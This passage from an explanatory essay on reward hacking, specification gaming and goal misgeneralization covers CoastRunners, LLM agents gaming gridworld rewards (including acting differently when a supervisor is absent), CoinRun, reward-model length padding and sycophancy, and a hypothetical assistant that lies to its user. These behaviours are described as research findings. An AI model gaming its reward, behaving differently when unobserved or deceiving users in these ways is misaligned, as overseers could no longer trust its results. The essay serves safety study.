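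*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as ordinary human play, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. CoastRunners plausibly meets this definition too, because people who play normally both collect points as they progress and finish races.

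Neither definition measures how bad the outcome is. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that theoretical results on misspecified objectives typically don't separate suboptimal outcomes from catastrophic ones. As a first step, they propose checking whether the outcome is worse than it would have been with no agent at all, a standard by which a simulated boat going in circles is harmless.

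Both definitions compare policies in a single environment, so hacking needs no distribution shift. The boat circled on the same track where it had trained, and only its behaviour changed. Points go together with progress for someone trying to win the race, but that correlation broke when training optimised for points alone. Correlations also break in shortcut learning, but here the bad behaviour counted as a success under the CoastRunners score.

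### The genie and the letter of the wish

People often compare AI systems to a genie who grants the letter of a wish and ignores its spirit, and the comparison fits specification gaming well. Krakovna and colleagues use the myth of King Midas, who asks that everything he touches turn to gold and then finds that his food does too. In CoastRunners, the boat's goal was to score as many points as possible, and it scored more than people do. As in such stories, the remedy is to state the goal more carefully.

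The X-ray classifier and the apple-picking robot are different because they failed to follow even the letter of the wish. The labels recorded pneumonia, so a literal-minded genie would have diagnosed pneumonia at every hospital. The grower asked for apples in the crate, so the genie would have put them there wherever the crate stood. Rewording the wish therefore wouldn't help in either case. If the wish were only "do well on these training examples", almost any training failure would count as a granted wish, and the comparison would lose its use.

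The comparison to a genie is also a little misleading for the boat. A genie hears the wish and may understand what the person meant, but the boat received no instructions in words. Training reinforced whatever earned points, and nothing in the reward indicated that finishing the race mattered.

### Bugs in a simulator

Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification, so they also treat exploiting simulator bugs as specification gaming. In one of their examples, a simulated robot meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute this to a wrong assumption about the simulator's physics. Designers could make a similar mistake in the real world, for instance by assuming that a traffic-routing system's software has no security holes.

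*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this view some mathematical support. It compares two versions of an environment, such as a simulator and the real world, that use the same reward. The simulator is exploitable if one policy earns more reward than another in the simulator but less in the real world. The paper proves that every such case can be restated as reward hacking, but that some reward hacking can't be restated as an error in the simulator. Suppose an agent is rewarded only for pressing one of two buttons. Rewarding the wrong button would be a serious mistake, but no error in the simulated physics could change which button gives the reward. The paper also finds that simulator errors become more dangerous the further ahead an agent plans. Its simplest upper bound on the disagreement between the two versions grows with the square of the planning horizon.

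The proof doesn't fully settle how to classify simulator bugs, because real use brings in a second environment. The sliding robot failed inside the simulator, where somebody wanted it to walk. Another robot might walk well in the simulator by relying on the unrealistic grip of the simulated floor, then fall over on a real one. Geirhos and colleagues would call this shortcut learning. They think the gap between simulated and real performance arises partly because policies adapt to specific details of the simulation, and they report that varying colours, textures and lighting helps a lot. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests viewing the failures studied by Langosco and colleagues, the standard examples of goal misgeneralization, as exploitation of a training-time model of the world.

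It seems most useful to score the behaviour where it went wrong. If the sliding robot earns a high reward in the simulator, the specification is at fault. If the walking robot earns a high reward in the simulator but almost none on the real floor, the reward works as intended, and the simulator needs to be more realistic or more varied.

### The paused game of Tetris

Geirhos and colleagues also use the word "shortcut" for loopholes in a reward function. Their example is an algorithm that paused Tetris to avoid losing. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022), a paper on preventing shortcuts, follows their usage and includes reinforcement learning among the areas where shortcuts occur.

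In both cases a system finds an easier way to score well, but a shortcut, by their own definition, fails under harder test conditions. Pausing prevents a loss in any game of Tetris, however hard, so testing the algorithm on new games by the same measure wouldn't reveal the problem. "Specification gaming" is therefore the better name.

The Tetris program complicates this slightly, because nobody wrote a reward function for it. *The first level of super mario bros. is easy with lexicographic orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays Nintendo games. It infers a measure of progress from a short recording of a person playing, by finding values in the console's memory that tend to increase. It then searches for button presses that increase those values. A short recording fits many measures of progress, so the first stage was underspecified. The second stage exploited whichever measure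 the first had inferred, and a frozen game evidently scored higher on it than a lost one. Training a chatbot with a reward model learned from human ratings involves the same two stages.

### Language models on a small racetrack

AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, includes a Boat Race much like CoastRunners. The agent moves around a circuit and gets a reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. It can also get rewards by stepping on and off a single arrow tile. The environment records both an observed reward, which designers can use for training, and a hidden score for what they want, which here is progress around the circuit.

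In June 2026, Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted nine of these environments to text and tested four language models from 2025 on them, with up to 50 moves per episode. The prompts showed the grid and the available moves but left out the goal and the reward rule. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward in four of the environments. These are the average Boat Race scores:

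| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, after training | about 22 | about 0 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps, while the trained models learned to step back and forth on one arrow tile. Both of their scores were between about −23 and −35 before training, so training also improved the hidden score, but it stopped improving near zero.

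Çağatan and Zhao present this as reward hacking, but it is a less clear case than CoastRunners. Completing laps earned an observed reward of 24, only slightly more than the 22 for going back and forth, and the models settled on the behaviour they found first. Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration. The models were competent enough to find a nearby source of reward immediately, so they never tried a full lap.

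The Boat Race reward is still hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, because the observed reward and the hidden score rank GPT-5-mini and the trained models in opposite orders. GPT-5-mini earned less observed reward than the trained models (9 against 22) but had a higher hidden score (13 against about 0).

Results from models that weren't trained on the task are weaker evidence of gaming, because those models didn't know the reward rule. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, so some of the failure came from not knowing the task.

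Another environment, Absent Supervisor, shows specification gaming more clearly. A short path crosses a tile that reduces the agent's observed reward only when a supervisor is present, but reduces its hidden score either way. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. In further experiments, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the behaviour, and giving more precise credit to individual moves made no difference. This makes sense if the short path really does give more reward when the supervisor is absent.

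In the other two training environments, the observed reward matched the designers' aim. In one, the models had to cope with a changed layout, and training worked at every model size. In the second, the models had to reach a goal on an island, but most learned to walk into the water instead. They lost a point for each move, so drowning quickly scored higher than wandering around. Reaching the goal would have scored far higher than either, so these models had failed to find the best behaviour under a correct reward.

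### Diagnosing the boat

The training feedback in CoastRunners clearly rewarded the bad behaviour, which anyone could check by comparing the boat's score with the scores of human players. The case is weaker for the gridworld Boat Race, because going back and forth earned about as much as racing but not more.

The second question is whether the training data separated the intended rule from the learned one. Racing and circling look very different on the training track, and the score separated them but favoured circling. More experience would not have helped, because the boat already had all it needed. Coding models that cheat on tests can have the same problem when passing the tests earns the reward.

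The boat also failed by competently pursuing something other than the intended goal, not by making a wrong prediction. Circling the lagoon required precise timing. The fires and collisions didn't lower the boat's score enough to matter, though they look incompetent to someone watching a race.

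## The game agent that ran past the coin

Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which scored points without finishing its race, an agent in the game CoinRun finished the course without scoring. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* made the CoinRun agent the standard example of a system that learns the wrong goal from a correct reward.

CoinRun is a simple platform game in the style of Sonic. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test how well agents handle levels they haven't seen. A program generates as many levels as the experimenters want. The character starts at the far left, the coin is at the far right, and the obstacles between them kill the character on contact. The only reward is for getting the coin. A level ends when the character gets the coin, dies, or runs out of time after 1,000 time steps.

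Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay next to the wall at the right-hand end. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When the experimenters then moved the coin to a random accessible place in each level, the agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and averaged the results over ten training runs. Their agents also ran to the end and typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level.

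### The invisible coin

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes, because the coin is often in its way, so raw success rates are misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that only cycled between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got the coin in 55.50%. The small difference plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

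Shah and colleagues used a neater control: they made the coin invisible, and the agent's score hardly changed. Hiding the coin would have lowered the score if the agent had been steering towards coins it could see.

Langosco and colleagues also estimated how often their agents would touch an invisible coin. Agents trained only with coins at the end missed the visible coin somewhat less often than expected from this baseline. The coin may therefore have slightly influenced those agents, but not nearly enough to make them seek it out.

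The goal "get to the end of the level" is also ambiguous. The training method used an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave high estimates at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and seemed to respond strongly to the end wall. To test whether the actor was also aiming for the wall, the experimenters made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. So the actor had learned something like "move right", while the critic had learned something closer to "be at the wall". Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one.

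### Moving some of the coins in training

A surprisingly small change to training fixed the problem in CoinRun. When Shah and colleagues placed the training coins at random within the last 20% of each level, the agents learned to collect coins anywhere in a level.

This would help because an agent that jumps over a coin just before the wall gets no reward for reaching the wall, so training favours going for the coin. The agents' success in collecting coins near the start is harder to explain, because the rule "run to the last fifth of the level, then look for the coin" would have worked equally well in training. Inductive bias seems to have favoured the intended goal here, though it had favoured an unintended one in the original experiment.

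Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Other tasks need more variety. In one of their mazes, a simulated mouse had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When they placed the cheese anywhere in a gradually larger region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

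*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested smaller proportions of levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, using three similar grid worlds. In two of them, ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until these levels made up about 10% of the total. In the third, 1% was enough.

The paper also proves that a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose the total reward in each level is between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of training levels separates the two goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most α in average reward. Real training stops short of the best possible average, say within ε of it. If α ≤ ε, training can produce an agent with the wrong goal and still count as successful. With 1% of levels separating the goals, ignoring the coin lowers average reward by at most 0.01, so training that only gets within 0.02 of the optimum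 might never correct this. The theorem shows only that this can happen, since inductive bias may still favour the right goal. The paper's method instead concentrates training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward.

### The full test for goal misgeneralization

A low score in a new situation is not enough to show that a system has learned the wrong goal. The test from *Goal Misgeneralization*, mentioned earlier with the X-ray classifier, has three conditions: in the new situation, the system can achieve the intended goal, its behaviour doesn't fit that goal, and its behaviour fits some other goal.

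Langosco and colleagues' definition requires low reward together with goal-directed behaviour, but it doesn't include the first condition. Shah and colleagues add that condition because a system that can't achieve the intended goal in the new situation has a capability problem, whatever else it is doing.

The CoinRun agent clearly meets the second and third conditions. The first requires that the agent could learn to collect moved coins quickly, compared with learning from scratch. Armstrong and colleagues provide some evidence that it could. Their proprietary algorithm used images from the new levels, without any reward information, to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could pick the right one by comparing two pictures. After 100,000 further time steps of training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin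 in 71.70% of levels. The standard agent had trained for 200 million steps, 2,000 times as many. The agent presumably had much of the necessary skill already, though 71.70% is still well short of reliable.

Langosco and colleagues express the difference between goal-directed and broken behaviour as a comparison of probabilities. Let τ be the path an agent takes. One explanation of τ is that an agent is pursuing some reward function, which gives the path probability p_agt(τ). The other is that a "device" is following a fixed policy that nobody optimised for a goal, which gives it probability p_dev(τ). If the reward is low in the new situation but, on average,

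p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ),

the failure counts as goal misgeneralization.

They tested this on constructed paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The probability of the "agent" explanation was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to where the goal used to be, and about 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random, so the definition sorts clear examples correctly. However, the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

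### Following an anti-expert

In another experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization*, one agent failed in two ways. The agent came from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which showed that an agent rewarded only for its own results can learn to imitate an expert.

The agent moves around a simulated 3D landscape with obstacles and five coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres in an order that changes randomly between episodes. It gets a positive reward for going to the correct next sphere and a negative reward for going to a wrong one. Training sometimes included an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order and could disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot, remember the order, and continue alone.

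Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it anyway, accumulated negative reward, and did far worse than a policy that chose actions at random. The agent received its past rewards as part of its observations, so in principle it had the information it needed to stop.

For comparison, the researchers also turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is a capability failure, because the behaviour served no goal well. When it was paired with the anti-expert, the agent still found its way around obstacles and was very good at following its partner.

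The first condition of the test is harder to check here. To do well beside an anti-expert, the agent would have to abandon its partner after a penalty and find the right order by trial and error. The paper lists the agent's capabilities as crossing the landscape and imitating another agent, but neither shows that it could do this. If it couldn't learn this with a little tuning, the case would fail the paper's test.

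The experiment is valuable partly because nobody designed the agent to misgeneralize. Many of the paper's other examples and the CoinRun test were built to produce misgeneralization, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens in practice.

### Two explanations for the same flight bookings

The problem doesn't require a neural network. In a toy example from *Goal Misgeneralization*, an assistant learns to book flights for Alice from her past choices. It scores each flight as

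θ_cost × cost + θ_stops × stops + θ_night × night,

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and it books the flight with the highest score. Training consists of searching for weights that predict what Alice chose.

Alice's real weights are (−1, −5, −3) for cost, stops and night flights. She likes cheap flights, dislikes night flights and strongly dislikes stops. The assistant happens to learn (1, −5, 2), so it prefers expensive flights and night flights. The table shows the scores for two past bookings, followed by an invented new choice.

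| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with learned weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First booking** | | |
| Non-stop, night, cost 7 (chosen) | −10 | 9 |
| One stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| One stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| **Second booking** | | |
| Non-stop, night, cost 8 (chosen) | −11 | 10 |
| One stop, night, cost 5 | −13 | 2 |
| One stop, day, cost 7 | −12 | 2 |
| **New choice** | | |
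| Non-stop, day, cost 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Non-stop, night, cost 9 | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights predict both past bookings perfectly. For the new choice, Alice would take the cheap day flight, but the assistant books the expensive night flight.

The past bookings say very little about cost or night because Alice chose the only non-stop flight each time. Requiring the chosen flight to score at least as high as each alternative gives four inequalities, which simplify to two:

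θ_stops ≤ 3θ_cost, and θ_stops ≤ θ_night − |θ_cost|.

Any weights that penalise stops heavily enough compared with the other two features would fit Alice's bookings, so the weights for cost and night could each be positive or negative. More bookings of the same kind wouldn't show which weights are right, but seeing Alice choose the cheap day flight over the expensive night one would rule out the learned weights. An assistant that kept both sets of weights could also ask her whenever they led to different choices.

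This case meets the full test more clearly than the agents do. Shah and colleagues assume that "quick tuning" means changing the weights directly, so the assistant counts as capable of the intended task because it would book the right flight with Alice's weights. Its behaviour instead fits the goal described by (1, −5, 2), but it also fits (0.999, −5, 2) and countless others, so the test doesn't identify one true goal.

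### Shortcut learning in an agent

The CoinRun agent arguably took a shortcut. Its rule worked on levels like those in training, where the coin happened to be at the right-hand end, and failed when the coin was moved. That fits Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut, and the usual remedy for shortcuts fixed it, which is to train on data where the accidental link doesn't hold. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* accepts the similarity but says that goal misgeneralization emphasises shortcut *reward functions*. On this view, the agent's shortcut was in the goal it learned.

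Agents can also take shortcuts that have little to do with aims. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes "policy confounding", in which an agent's own behaviour creates the correlation that misleads it. For example, a delivery robot that always takes the same corridor in the same way can tell where it is from the number of steps it has taken, so it may learn to turn right after twenty steps. The step count matches its position only while it keeps to this routine, so if a parked trolley slows it down, it turns into a wall.

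Pushing an agent off its path is a fairly good way to tell a habit from a goal. The robot's habit stops working, whereas an agent pursuing a destination finds another way there. The CoinRun agent faced unfamiliar terrain in every test level and still reached the end, so it had not just memorised a sequence of moves. There was no comparable evidence from the X-ray classifier.

Still, "move right" is a very limited goal. It describes a direction more than an outcome, and an agent that jumps against a wall indefinitely shows little foresight. Shortcut learning seems to explain how the CoinRun agent acquired its rule, and goal misgeneralization seems to describe how the agent then used its skills to follow it.

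### What competence adds to the danger

In CoinRun itself, competence did no harm, because an agent that ran past the coin got no reward, the same as one that fell into lava. Competence even helped, because an agent running competently to the right picked up many coins by accident, while one stuck at the start would have picked up hardly any.

The anti-expert experiment allowed worse outcomes. According to Shah and colleagues, doing nothing or acting randomly would usually earn a reward of 0 or 1, while following the anti-expert led to a large negative reward. The agent needed its navigation skills to reach one wrong sphere after another, so a less capable agent would have lost less reward.

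This affects which problems are worth fixing first. Training the agent on upside-down views until it could handle them would fix the capability failure, but the agent could then follow an anti-expert in situations where it used to get stuck. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* makes the general point that making capabilities more robust could worsen outcomes if the goal stays wrong.

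A more capable system also has more ways to pursue its goal. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. It learned to schedule restaurant meetings rather than the meetings she prefers. When she asks for a video call during the pandemic, the assistant persuades her to go to a restaurant by falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. The example is hypothetical, but it shows why competence matters more when a system can persuade people than when it can only run and jump, like the CoinRun agent.

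### Predicting what an agent will pursue

The formal picture allows several goals to fit the same training but doesn't specify which one an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict this from an agent's training history.

The experimenters trained 298 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one training stage, and others had a second stage with a different object. Some also saw distractor objects that earned no reward. The experimenters then put each agent in 276 test environments, one for every pair of 24 objects, and ran 100 episodes in each. They recorded which object the agent reached first, if any. Most of these tests had no right answer, since training on red crosses doesn't determine whether a blue cross is better than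 a red ring.

The agents' choices were nevertheless fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This supports saying that the agents have preferences, at least as a summary of their behaviour.

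Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But which feature mattered more depended on the object. An agent trained on red crosses mainly went for crosses, while one trained on red diamonds mainly went for red things. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that colour could outweigh shape in similar networks. In one of their mazes, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

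Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, training on the first could keep the agent from learning much about the second. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red even more, but valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

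Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model that they call latent policy gradients. It represents each agent with ten numbers, one for each colour or shape. An object's value v depends on the numbers for its two features, and the predicted chance that the agent goes to it, when the alternative is reaching nothing, is

e^v / (1 + e^v).

The model simulates training by raising the value of the goal object towards a fixed target. Some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect another.

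In a simplified version, suppose all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect each other, every feature value starts at 0, and the target value is 1. An object's value is then the sum of its two feature values, and training splits any shortfall equally between them.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
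| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the values for blue and diamond persist because nothing in the second stage lowers them. In the third row, the red cross starts the second stage with a value of 0.5 because it is red. Only 0.5 remains to be learned, and half of that goes to red, so the value for crosses stays low. Reversing the order, as in the last row, swaps the values for diamonds and crosses. If the two goals share no features, the order makes no difference in this simplified model, and Brown and Young didn't find a strong order effect in those cases either.

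The full model has 57 adjustable settings shared by all the agents. In 87.71% of cases, it correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often. That figure includes episodes where the agent reached neither object, and without them it falls to 79.03%. Both figures come from the agents Brown and Young used to fit the settings. They also tested the model on training histories it had not been fitted to. Its prediction error there, where 0 is perfect, was 0.153, compared with 0.151 for the full fit and 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely.

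A version that considered only the last training stage did clearly worse than the full model, with an error of 0.207 on held-out histories. But a version that ignored the order of the stages had an error of 0.155, nearly as low as the full model's. So the order of the stages does affect the agents' behaviour, but it explains only a small part of it.

These results come from one network design, one training algorithm and one type of maze, with a single training run per agent. It is unknown whether anything similar would work for large language models, which also go through several stages of training. But the results suggest that someone who looks only at the last stage of training could miss goals that remain from an earlier stage.

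### Diagnosing the runner

The CoinRun agent earned no reward for running past the coin, so scoring that behaviour with the original reward function reveals the failure. The agent that followed the anti-expert received a negative reward. Its training included an extra task, predicting where its partner was, which may have made it pay more attention to the partner, but it earned no reward for following.

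Training data can separate two goals to varying degrees. The original CoinRun levels didn't separate them at all. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, the training data separated the goals too weakly. An agent had to collect apples, which earned reward, while avoiding monsters. It could also pick up shields, which protected it but earned no reward. It trained only on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around and shields were very useful. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, solved the problem.

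The CoinRun agent also competently pursued something other than the coin, though "move right" is barely a goal. A wrong prediction alone wouldn't have taken the character past all the obstacles to the far wall. The agent with the upside-down view neither pursued anything competently nor relied on an identifiable shortcut.

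## Reward models trained on human preferences

The boat and the CoinRun agent trained on scores that a game's code calculated. Nobody can write code that calculates how good a chatbot's answer is, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as the chatbot's reward. This method, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, involves two trained systems, and one kind of failure in the reward model can cause another kind in the chatbot.

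### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the method up to neural networks that play video games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. From 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, which are hard to describe in a hand-written reward function.

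Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They used three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers written by the models. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the results of these comparisons.
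3. The chatbot answered about 31,000 prompts without any human ratings. The reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y). The predicted probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ depends on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))).

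Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. This is supervised learning with the raters' choices as labels, so a reward model can learn shortcuts just as an X-ray classifier can.

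In the third step, the chatbot's reward also includes a penalty:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot would have given answer y before this step, and π(y|x) is the probability now. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times as likely loses about 0.46 points. The average of the logarithm over the chatbot's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to reduce over-optimisation, in which further training against a reward model makes the answers worse.

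Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with this method, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The labels were noisy, since contractors agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices correctly predicted 69.6% of other contractors' choices.

### The shortcut to longer answers

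*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied what chatbots learn from reward models, using three sets of comparisons. WebGPT has human ratings of long answers to questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has preferences that a language model generated.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
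| Correlation between length and learned reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer length before reinforcement learning (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer length afterwards (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward increase not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process. For the last row, the researchers sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. On WebGPT it had hardly risen, so the chatbot got almost all of its extra reward by writing longer answers. Stack may look better partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length.

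Surprisingly, a slight preference for longer answers in the ratings became a strong one in the reward model. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confident the reward model was about each comparison during training. For most comparisons, it never became confident either way. Its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. It had apparently learned a lot from a small set of easy examples in which the longer answer won, and little about what else the raters valued.

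A reward model that relies mainly on length is an example of shortcut learning. The chatbot's failure is different because it trains on the reward model's scores, not on the ratings. The longer WebGPT answer won only 56 of every 100 comparisons, but with such a reward model, adding words raises the score for nearly every prompt. The chatbot then earns reward for padding that the raters would have disliked, which is specification gaming with the reward model as the hackable proxy. Training the chatbot on more prompts would only reinforce the padding, just as more tracks with lagoons would have reinforced the boat's circling.

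Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on an answer's length and was highest at a chosen target length. Language models standing in for human raters preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the normal reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

This doesn't show that the improvement came only from longer answers. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave win rates of 48%, 57% and 52%, although these answers were about as long or longer. Length-only training also worked less well without the KL penalty, with win rates of 53%, 58% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the chatbot had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

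When a reward model favors longer answers, the diagnosis depends on why raters preferred them. If raters chose longer answers because they contained more useful information, the ratings were right and the reward model learned a shortcut. If the length itself impressed raters, the feedback was misspecified. How often raters chose the longer answer doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The same uncertainty applies to agreeable answers. Wang and colleagues group sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, with excessive length. They regard both as surface features that become too important when training compresses many human criteria into one number, and warn that such habits can develop into worse behaviour. Suppose that 80% of the opinions users express in the training prompts are correct. Careful raters would usually prefer answers that agree with the user, and the reward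 model might learn the shortcut of scoring agreement instead of accuracy. But if raters shared the users' mistakes and preferred agreement there too, even a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would reward sycophancy.

### When optimisation goes too far

Measuring over-optimisation requires a huge number of human ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose "gold" scores counted as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train and validate smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

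The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score then follows the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α sets how fast quality improves at first and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. (This β has nothing to do with the penalty above.) Quality peaks at d = α/2β. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so one can calculate the whole curve. The last column below uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

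| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from ten. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, then found that it held up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

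Random error in the reward model would not normally cause the fall. Suppose the learned reward is the true quality plus independent noise, both follow bell curves, and they vary equally. An answer that scores 2 points above average then has a true quality 1 point above average, on average. Half of the expected gain is real, so more optimisation still helps. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different distribution or that something besides noise is involved. A systematic error such as a preference for padding would fit, because optimisation selects the answers that the reward model overrates.

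More comparisons reduced the problem. Reward models of every size barely beat guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not change it. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is some evidence against the expectation that stronger systems find more loopholes, although it compares only two sizes.

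Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also over-optimise when GPT-4 judges quality. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

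In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with newer models and asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to produce up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 prompts, then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on those comparisons.

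Their theory treats the problem as picking a good answer from a large pool. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of N random answers is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) better than the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they can't support a choice better than the best of 2M. Aouad and colleagues combine this with a similar limit for the KL divergence K:

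average gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

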